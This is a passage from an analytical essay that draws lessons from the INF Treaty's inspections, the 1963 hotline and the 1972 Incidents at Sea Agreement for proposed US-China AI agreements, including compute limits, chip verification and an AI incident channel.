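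Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue in May 2026, after 16 months of American talk about winning, so the framing has not made talks impossible. There is little sign that it produced them either, since Chinese and American officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024. The dialogue would be a better test if American negotiators followed Zhao's advice on nuclear weapons and offered to limit something in which the United States leads. In AI, the obvious candidate is the size of the largest training runs, but an administration committed to winning would find that concession the hardest to explain at home.

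## The INF Treaty, unequal cuts and inspection

In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to negotiate about medium-range missiles separately from SDI, and on 8 December he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

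Russian critics of the treaty remember those two numbers, but people who design AI agreements are more interested in the inspectors. Each country let the other's inspectors monitor the gate of one of its missile factories.

### Why Moscow cut more

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could carry three warheads to any part of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy American missiles in response while offering to negotiate. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* counts 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles for West Germany and 464 cruise missiles spread over five countries. The Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983.

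The best recent Russian study, Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, attributes the unequal cuts mainly to large Soviet missile reserves, which the army would have deployed only before or during a war. The data that the two governments exchanged in November 1987 only partly support this. By Richter's figures, the Soviet Union had 979 undeployed missiles and the United States had 430, but the Soviet Union also had about twice as many deployed missiles, 857 to 429.

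The two sides' missiles also differed in what they could hit. The American missiles in Western Europe could strike the Soviet Union, while the Soviet missiles could strike America's allies but could not reach the United States from their existing bases. So although Moscow gave up more weapons, it removed a threat to its own territory, while Washington removed one to its allies. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the agreement "hugely unequal" but say that Soviet leaders still thought it served the national interest. They trace Gorbachev's 1986 disarmament proposals to the General Staff, whose planners had concluded in the 1970s that their armies could not advance across a radioactive Germany. The planners therefore had good military reasons to want NATO's nuclear missiles gone. Gorbachev then went further than the generals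 had intended.

### The Pershing II and the Oka

Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II more than any other missile, and Gorbachev called it "a gun to our temple". The Soviet military put its range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany, and Gorbachev said its flight time was five or six minutes. Chekov shows that the real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. The United States had published the lower figure in the early 1980s, but diplomats at the Soviet embassy in Washington could not believe that Americans would build a missile that fell short of Moscow. Their disbelief was reasonable, because a government planning a surprise attack would also have published a low figure.

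Chekov adds that engineers had seen technical problems in nine of 18 test launches, and that Moscow had already improved its radars and command system. He still thinks the missiles increased the threat to the Soviet Union, but by less than its leaders believed. Gorbachev therefore made concessions partly to remove a danger that did not exist.

The Oka, which NATO called the SS-23, was a new Soviet missile with a declared range of 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. In April 1987 George Shultz, the American secretary of state, pressed Gorbachev to include it anyway. Gorbachev agreed, and the Soviet Union destroyed 239 of the missiles. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which published records of the talks, the concession allowed a breakthrough but angered the Soviet military.

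Some Russian experts say that Gorbachev traded the Oka for the cancellation of two planned American missiles, one of them a short-range weapon for Europe. Chekov finds no such bargain on the American side. When Gorbachev complained in May 1989 that Washington was still developing the short-range missile, an American official answered that the treaty covered the Oka because it could fly more than 500 kilometres, and that nobody had discussed the new missile. The Soviet foreign minister then threatened to stop destroying Okas, and within weeks NATO postponed the new missile. Chekov attributes the postponement to the large cuts in the Soviet army that Gorbachev had announced the previous December, which let the West German government resist the missile, although the threat seemed to have worked. The United States dropped the missile in 1990, after the communist governments of Eastern Europe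 had fallen.

Gorbachev could have avoided this grievance by getting the trade in writing or by not making it. Negotiators on AI will also be tempted to rely on unwritten trades, because a side that badly wants a deal tends to make a concession and assume the other side understands what it owes in return.

### Inspection, from data exchange to the factory gate

For decades, Soviet governments had treated foreign inspectors as spies. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, dates the change to 1985 and 1986, when Gorbachev's government gave in to Western proposals for on-site inspection of military activities in Europe. In March 1987 the Americans proposed INF inspections at any time and place, and to their surprise Moscow accepted. The National Security Archive's documents show Gorbachev offering Shultz more inspection than Washington was ready for.

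Later that year, Time reported, American negotiators in Geneva relaxed their own demands for inspection, although Reagan and other conservatives had long insisted on the strictest possible checks. One American negotiator, in ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty Part III Crossing the Finish Line* (2016), blames the delay in settling the issue on a "dream, nightmare" syndrome, in which Americans dreamed of sending inspectors anywhere in the Soviet Union but had nightmares about Soviet inspectors doing the same in America.

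The two governments settled on these checks, which Richter describes in detail:

| Check | When | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | November 1987, with updates every six months | The number, type and location of all missiles and launchers |
| Baseline inspections | July and August 1988 | Whether the declared numbers were right |
| Elimination inspections | Until May 1991 | That crews had burned, crushed, cut up or blown up the missiles |
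| Close-out inspections | Within 60 days of a base's scheduled closure | That the base had stopped its missile work |
| Short-notice inspections | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five | That no missiles had come back |
| Portal monitoring | From July 1988, for up to 13 years | That no banned missiles were leaving the factory |

For a short-notice inspection, a team of up to ten gave at least 16 hours' warning before it landed. It named the site between four and 24 hours after landing, and the hosts then had one hour to stop all missiles from leaving and nine hours to get the team there. Only the hosts could take photographs. The inspectors recorded facts, and their governments decided whether those facts amounted to a violation. The right to go anywhere had been dropped, so teams could visit only the declared sites. Each side used satellites to monitor the rest of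 the other's territory, and both promised not to hide missiles from them.

Checking what left the factories was harder. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked alike, and they travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25, according to an official history, the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant but were never allowed inside. They weighed and measured the wagons that came out, X-rayed them to find the length of the second stage, and could have a canister opened eight times a year. Soviet negotiators had suggested the sensors.

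Gorbachev wanted the same rights in America. "We insisted that it would apply to the American factory in Utah," he told The Moscow Times (2012). The plant, at Magna, had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. It became the only American defence plant ever to host permanent Soviet inspectors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

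The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990 over the X-ray machine. Soviet officials had objected to its safety and to the question of who would keep the tapes, and on 9 March they sent out three wagons without letting the Americans scan them. The American commander took photographs and had one canister opened, and the US government protested formally. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures, and the machine was running by the end of the month. The dispute did not grow into a wider one because both governments wanted the treaty to succeed.

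Inspection at Votkinsk worked because the inspectors only had to check for a difference of 20 centimetres, which they could do without seeing how the Soviet Union built its missiles. Soviet openness also had limits. While Americans X-rayed wagons in the Urals, Biopreparat was still secretly developing germ weapons.

### "Unilateral disarmament"

In December 2018 Vladimir Putin called the treaty "unilateral disarmament". He said the United States had missiles at sea and in the air while the Soviet Union had only the ground-launched ones it gave up, and that "God only knows" why Soviet leaders had agreed, according to Interfax's *Putin describes INF Treaty as unilateral disarmament of USSR*. Chekov's figures for January 1991 contradict him. The Soviet Union had 800 nuclear cruise missiles for its bombers, compared with 1,700 for the United States, and 146 for its ships and submarines, compared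 with 350.

A weaker version of the complaint is sound. The United States had about twice as many of the missiles the treaty did not cover as the Soviet Union had, and later agreements hardly limited them. No agreement ever limited conventional cruise missiles at sea, which suit a naval power better than a land power. Chekov quotes the American analyst Michael Kofman, who called the treaty "one of America's best arms control deals" for that reason.

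Gorbachev defended the treaty in February 2019, writing that it had protected Russia by keeping weapons capable of a "decapitation strike" away from its borders. He said that senior officials who missed the old missiles had criticised it unfairly, but that the government in Moscow had come to want it preserved. He also asked what "extraordinary events" had threatened the supreme interests of the United States, which spent far more on its military than any rival. His defence relies on the threat from the Pershing II, whose range he had overestimated, but the United States could have followed it with better missiles. Russian officials make the same argument today when they object to American missiles in Germany.

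### The American readings

Many Americans think that NATO got the treaty by deploying its missiles. George H. W. Bush said in 1988 that the Pershings had "forced the Soviets to the bargaining table". Brookings (2016) argues more carefully that Moscow had no reason to make concessions while it hoped protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment. It also credits Gorbachev's wish for a calmer world in which to reform his country.

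The deployment gave NATO something to trade, but it doesn't explain why the deal came four years later. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop tying a deal on the missiles to SDI. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his memorandum, he argued mainly from American politics. He thought that scandal had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, and that only a bold offer could produce an agreement in that time. The Politburo agreed the next day.

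The other American reading is that Russia cheated. In July 2014 Barack Obama wrote to Putin accusing Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. American officials later identified it as the 9M729. Mizin complains in *Saving the INF Treaty* (2018) that they had earlier pointed to two other missiles. Russia denied the charge and made others against the United States. Its main countercharge was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

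The treaty let a country use a fixed launcher on land to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test looked legal, but by his account the two together gave Russia a mobile missile of forbidden range.

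In December 2018 Russia refused to let Americans inspect the missile (*Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile*, The Moscow Times, 2018). The next month Russia showed foreign officers a canister and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away because looking at a missile does not show how far it can fly. Inspectors can measure length and weight, but range depends on fuel, payload and software. The Pershing II and the Oka had raised the same difficulty.

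The American case is probably right, since NATO allies with their own intelligence services supported it, though most of the evidence is secret. Mizin, a Russian arms control expert, thought deliberate cheating unlikely and suspected brinkmanship over missile defence. Neither side could ask for an inspection, because that right had expired in 2001. The negotiators had limited inspections to 13 years, roughly the time they expected the old missiles to take to become obsolete, and had not planned for new ones.

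### China and a treaty it never signed

China influenced the treaty even though it took no part in the negotiations. The Soviet Union kept 162 SS-20s east of the Urals, within range of China, and early versions of the deal would have left some of them there. Chekov describes how Beijing pressed for a worldwide ban and linked the cuts to better relations with Moscow. It also opposed including British and French missiles, in case its own were included next, and it got what it wanted on each point.

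China then built most of its missile force from the types the two superpowers had given up. Its DF-26 can fly about 4,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the American base on Guam. When Washington and Moscow proposed extending the ban to other countries, China had strong reason to refuse because, according to Mizin, the ban would have eliminated nearly all its missiles.

Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, blaming Russian violations, and it lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Chinese officials opposed the withdrawal. Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said that China would not join three-way talks and would take countermeasures if the United States deployed missiles in Asia. Tong Zhao reported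 from Beijing that specialists there thought the withdrawal was aimed largely at China.

Chekov, writing in Moscow, agrees that China was the real reason the United States left the treaty. He cites Trump's complaint about Chinese missiles, and an American admiral who told senators that the treaty put his forces at risk because China had not signed it. Yet Obama had accused Russia of violating the treaty four years earlier without leaving it, and a senior American general told Congress in 2017 that the armed forces could do everything they needed within its limits. Washington had a legal reason to leave because of the Russian missile and a military reason because of the Chinese ones. China wanted other countries to keep a treaty that it would not join. Any government in its position would want the same, so culture adds little to the explanation of China's stance.

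### Counting chips

Several proposals for AI borrow from this kind of inspection. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that cites the INF Treaty as a precedent. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites, and inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips at those sites.

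Some arithmetic explains the number 16. In training, an H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run at the limit takes

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

A computation that would take 16 chips about five years would take 10,000 chips three days. Satellites can reliably find a site only if it has at least about 10,000 chips, which corresponds to a power draw of 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses that estimate. It compares eight proposals and concludes that the search for hidden sites will fail before any other part of a verification system, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to locate the data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips, though it concentrated on the largest centres. It has traced about three-quarters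 of the chips to an owner. Because hidden sites are hard to find, the proposals rely heavily on tracking new chips from the few factories that can make them.

At known sites, inspectors could use the method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, inspectors check the declaration, and the chip-hours left unexplained must be too few for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run at the limit needs about a tenth of them, so inspectors must account for more than 90 per cent. At a site with 100,000 chips, they must account for more than 99 per cent.

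Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways of checking such declarations, and other authors add more. The methods differ in what they would give away:

| Method | What it checks | What it could give away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | That declared chips exist and stay put | Location, numbers and layout | Usable now, but needs many people |
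| Limits on data links | That small groups of chips cannot train together | Little about code or models | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Recorder at the outside connection | What enters and leaves the site | Customers' data and perhaps models | A design |
| Taps between chips | That the work matches the declaration | Models, data and code, if the tap leaks | Needs research |
| Power meters and re-run samples | That declared work explains the power used | The samples of code and data | Needs research |
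| Security features inside chips | What each chip has done | Potentially everything | Partly exists, but a state could probably defeat it |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any of these | Whatever the staff know | Usable now, but may miss loyal staff |

The verification methods that reveal the least about AI models mostly also provide the weakest evidence of compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now but notes that it does not allow continuous monitoring of a site. The strictest kind of audit, which would catch active deception, is not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart correctly argue that more access can make up for missing technology, but governments find access the hardest thing to grant.

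*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic on the cable between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors could check it later. Both governments could examine the device, and neither would have to trust the other's chips. The arrangement resembles the inspection post at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory, but a missile has to leave the factory to be useful, while a company or an army can train and use a model without moving it out of the building. Inspectors would therefore have to infer from the traffic what happened inside.

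Limits on AI also raise the old problem of missile range. Inspectors can measure chips and operations, as they could a missile's length and weight, but what matters is what a model can do. Better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a limit that is safe one year may not be safe the next. Baker and colleagues leave it to others to decide which technical limits would reduce the danger.

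### What each country could accept

American negotiators would ask for extensive inspection and then worry about being inspected themselves, as they did in 1987 and over the biological weapons protocol in 2001. American AI companies regard model weights as their most valuable secrets. Security features inside chips may appeal to American negotiators because American companies design most of the best chips. For the same reason, those features are the hardest for China to accept.

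*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests first testing checks, such as video tours of data centres, on exported chips and later using them for international agreements. This order makes technical sense, but it would make treaty inspection look to a Chinese official like a continuation of the export controls. A Chinese company that declared all its chips might also be giving Washington a list of smuggled ones. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China, which would be politically awkward for any American administration to defend.

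Wu Riqiang objects that an inspector who finds China's missiles also learns how to destroy them. A similar objection applies to data centres, because a plan of a centre's power supply and cooling would help a saboteur. But China does not refuse inspectors in general. Since joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it has received hundreds of international inspections, at chemical plants among other places. Those inspectors come from an international body, apply the same rules to every member and do not threaten the survival of a small nuclear force. This record suggests that China could accept chip counts and jointly built recorders under common rules well before it accepted American inspectors in its server rooms.

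Russia has few advanced chips to hide and would learn more from inspections than it revealed, so it could agree to broad access. It would certainly demand reciprocity. In 1987 five NATO countries had to admit Soviet inspectors to the American bases on their soil, and Moscow could ask for the same right at American companies' data centres abroad. The American and Chinese governments might question why Russia should have that right.

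### Whether "trust but verify" travels

Reagan took the phrase "trust, but verify" from a Russian proverb and quoted it so often that Gorbachev teased him about it at the signing ceremony. The American agency that carried out the inspections described the treaty as based on the phrase. The treaty made verification binding and brought American inspectors to a Soviet missile plant. The slogan probably had little to do with this, since Gorbachev was already offering more inspection than Washington wanted.

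In July 2020 Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, said that the rule with the Chinese Communist Party should be "distrust and verify". Scher and Thiergart use the same words neutrally, to argue that verification works with or without goodwill. They are right about the engineering, but a Chinese diplomat could easily associate the words with Pompeo. Gallagher's finding that Chinese leaders want signs of good intent before detailed checks also suggests that they could react badly to the phrase.

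Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao and his colleagues in Venice and Shanghai, have asked for verification when nobody presented it as a test of China's honesty. The American government could build on this by offering to put the first recorder on an American data centre and asking for one in China in return, as Gorbachev asked for inspections in Utah in return for inspections at Votkinsk.

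## Hotlines, naval rules and the US-China AI incident channel

The 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between Washington and Moscow are still in force, although the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START have all ended. The two surviving agreements are confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding without changing either side's forces, and they needed no inspectors. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to create something similar for AI, a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. American officials have tried for nearly 30 years, with mixed results, to get China to use naval rules and crisis telephones as the Soviet Union did, so the obvious worry is that messages on the new channel will go unanswered.

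### A teleprinter between two capitals

During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter from Nikita Khrushchev offering a way out took about 12 hours to reach the White House. Two days later, he had his acceptance of the final terms read on Radio Moscow because that was faster. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed a memorandum to set up a direct link, which began operating at the end of August.

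The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters rather than telephones. Text travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, so no interpreter had to translate on the spot during a crisis and both leaders had time to think. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature. The memorandum that set up the hotline required each government to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. It didn't list the situations in which to use the line or require anyone to reply.

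Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin first relied on the hotline in June 1967, when they exchanged some 20 messages during the Six-Day War. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. He told Kosygin that they were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Soviet commanders who saw American planes heading for the fighting might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining in. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not halt in Syria, and Johnson sent a calm reply while moving the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

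Leaders can also lie over a hotline. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 and killed its leader, Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to assure Jimmy Carter that the Afghan government had invited them. Nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war. The best evidence of its value comes from 1967, when both leaders used it to explain movements that looked threatening. Both governments have also paid to modernise it several times, which they probably would not have done if they thought it useless.

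In September 1971, Washington and Moscow signed a less famous agreement that is a closer precedent for AI. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The side that owned the weapon also had to do its best to make it harmless. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in both capitals, where staff on duty day and night exchange routine notices in agreed formats.

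### Rules for captains

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their crews tested each other's nerve. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow agreed in 1970.

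John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet Navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before the ABM Treaty was signed. It required captains to follow the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions. Ships watching others had to keep far enough away not to endanger them. Crews could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge, and pilots could not practise attacks on ships. Each navy promised three to five days' public notice of dangerous activities on the high seas, and captains received signals for explaining what they were about to do. The navies reported incidents through their attachés, and their officers met every year to review them.

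Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships. The Americans refused because it would have limited their surveillance, and the two sides left the distance to each captain's judgement.

By one commonly quoted count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by 1974. Relations were improving anyway, so the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement does not explain the whole drop. It faced a harder test in October 1973, when roughly 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. Some shadowed each other with missiles ready to fire, but there was no serious collision. The two navies also kept meeting in the early 1980s, after most other talks had stopped. In a 1985 article, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" for arms control and attributed much of this success to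 naval officers running it themselves, away from publicity.

But the 1972 agreement covered only the high seas and did not settle where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988 two American warships asserted a right of passage by sailing through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. The two governments settled the legal dispute the following year with a joint statement on passage through territorial waters. This was easier for them than it would be for most rivals because both had large navies that benefited from such passage.

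### Insurance and rank

American officials mostly regard measures like these as insurance that requires few concessions. The United States gave up no ships or missiles, and it could go on watching the Soviet fleet. If an accident happened anyway, the agreement gave officers a routine for explaining it. The United States doesn't have to like or trust a rival to agree to such measures, which helps explain why American governments that disagree about nearly every treaty have all offered China hotlines.

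Moscow also saw the agreements as a sign that the superpowers dealt with each other as equals. The hotline memorandum gave both governments the same duties, and at the yearly naval meetings Gorshkov's officers met the US Navy as equals while their own fleet was still the weaker one. Soviet sailors wanted to avoid collisions too, which is enough to explain why Moscow signed, but equal status helps to explain why Soviet and then Russian officers valued the contact when relations were bad. In March 2023, while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia, a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea, and the two defence ministers still spoke by telephone the next day.

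### Seat belts for a speeding driver

Chinese officials have a different objection to safety rules. They see foreign warships and aircraft near China as the source of the danger, and think that rules making these operations safer encourage more of them. American officials compare this to refusing to give seat belts to a speeding driver. Chinese officials made the objection most plainly in June 2023, after a Chinese destroyer cut across the path of an American one in the Taiwan Strait. Li Shangfu, then the defence minister, said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away, and asked why they came near China at all.

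The argument has a clear structure:

expected crises = encounters × chance of an accident × chance that it escalates

Suppose there are 100 encounters a year, one in 50 leads to an accident, and one accident in ten becomes a crisis. There would then be a crisis every five years on average. Rules that halve the accidents would reduce this to one every ten years. But if the United States then feels safe enough to double its patrols, the rate returns to one every five years, and China has twice as many American patrols off its coast.

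American officials can reply that the number of patrols depends on what Washington wants to learn and which maritime claims it wants to contest. They could also say that China creates the danger deliberately, since its pilots fly close to make patrol aircraft leave. It would be hard to show that rules have led to more patrols, because American policy towards China hardened over the same years.

The disagreement is also legal. China claims the right to restrict foreign military surveillance up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, while the United States and most other naval powers recognise no such right. A Chinese officer who signs rules for encounters with spy planes may therefore seem to accept that the planes can be there. Soviet captains off Crimea in 1988 reacted in much the same way to foreign ships whose presence they considered illegal, so this part of the objection comes from being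 the coastal state and doesn't require a cultural explanation. If so, it should weaken as China's navy sails farther from home. The roles were reversed in February 2025, when Chinese warships held a live-fire exercise between Australia and New Zealand and Australia complained about the short notice.

Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel now at Tsinghua University, has argued, contrary to the official view, that China and the United States can learn from how Washington and Moscow managed their encounters at sea. He used to handle foreign contacts for the Chinese military, so support for such rules is not confined to civilians.

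### The collision of 2001 and the calls of 2023

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials by telephone for hours. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after the American ambassador delivered a letter that included the words "very sorry" twice.

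The United States and China already had a presidential hotline and a maritime agreement, both from 1998. The maritime agreement set up meetings about safety but included no rules of conduct, and Chinese officers used the meetings largely to protest surveillance. In 2014 the two defence ministries added non-binding rules for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they extended them to aircraft. These rules are fairly similar to the Soviet-American ones.

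The US-China hotlines and naval rules did not work nearly as well. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China had suspended maritime meetings with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. His ministry said Washington had not created a "proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

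After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023 and agreed to resume military contacts, American officials reported a marked fall in risky interceptions. The rules had been the same during the rise and the fall, so political orders from Beijing seem to have made the difference. That weakens the American case for the rules, because they don't offer reliable protection if Beijing can abandon them just before a crisis. It also weakens the seat-belt argument, because Chinese leaders could make encounters safer when they wanted to, and there was no sign that more patrols followed.

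China was also leaving calls unanswered before the quarrel over American patrols. In March 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leaders. The operator insulted him and refused to connect the call, and Beijing then told the Soviet embassy to use diplomatic channels. China was the weaker side in 1969, as in 2001, and not answering gives a weaker side time and some leverage. Chinese officers also cannot speak for the party leadership until it has agreed on a position, which is slow. Both explanations seem more useful than a general Chinese dislike of hotlines, because China has taken some difficult calls. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley's Chinese counterpart took calls in which Milley, the senior American military officer, assured him that the United States was not about to attack.

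### Talks without trust

The Chinese ministry's remark about atmosphere implies that good relations have to come before communication. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator who now works in Vienna, argues the opposite. In 2025 he drew lessons from the Cold War, the most important of which is that adversaries do not have to trust each other before they talk.

The timing of both agreements supports him. The two governments signed the hotline memorandum eight months after they had nearly gone to war. Just before Warner and Gorshkov signed the naval agreement, the United States mined North Vietnam's main harbour with Soviet merchant ships in port, and Brezhnev still received Richard Nixon in Moscow. Any trust that developed between the two navies came from years of meetings and of seeing each other keep the rules.

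Sokov's lesson conflicts with Gallagher's finding that Chinese leaders want signs of good intent before they discuss details. Both may be right, each about a different rival. A Chinese official could also point out that in 1972 the Soviet Union had enough missiles to be sure of American attention, so it could risk talking while relations were bad. A weaker country may worry that talking then looks like giving in. That worry should matter less in Beijing now than it did in 2001.

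### From Geneva to Shenzhen

At their meeting in California, Biden and Xi also agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese protested against American technology restrictions and wanted the UN to be the main forum. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no second round before Biden left office.

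In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start again. The work passed to Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles trade with the United States. They met in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) described the talks as preparation for the summit. The Americans proposed a dialogue that would let each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Bessent wanted more transparency between what he called "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

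Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel at their summit on 23–25 September. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

The next exchange was due in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on the 10th that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and that the two sides would share ways of testing advanced models before release. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China in Shenzhen"), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), Xie offered wider cooperation on trade, technology and culture, but only Bessent spoke of testing methods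 and a warning channel.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They discussed AI, so the November exchange took place in the loosest sense. According to the Chinese state account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi called for closer communication and coordination against the security risks of AI and wanted to ensure that it stays under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

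The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working channel. Neither does Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks on his return, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The achievement he named was a pledge to involve humans in military AI decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt. The same day, at the regional summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Officials may have made progress on the channel in private, but in November the two governments announced only a principle, with no mechanism for carrying it out. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

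### Two texts of one agreement

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) give the American and Chinese governments' versions of the September agreement. Their sentences on AI match almost word for word, so negotiators must have agreed on the wording, and the few differences are probably deliberate.

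| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" a dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of one |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
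| Shared vocabulary | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The last and most striking difference is in terminology. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, and the White House announced that the Chinese side had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Chinese texts published since then do not reflect that agreement. In Xiong's account of Shenzhen, Xi talks about artificial intelligence, and "super intelligence" appears only where the article reports Trump's words. Phoenix put the term in quotation marks.

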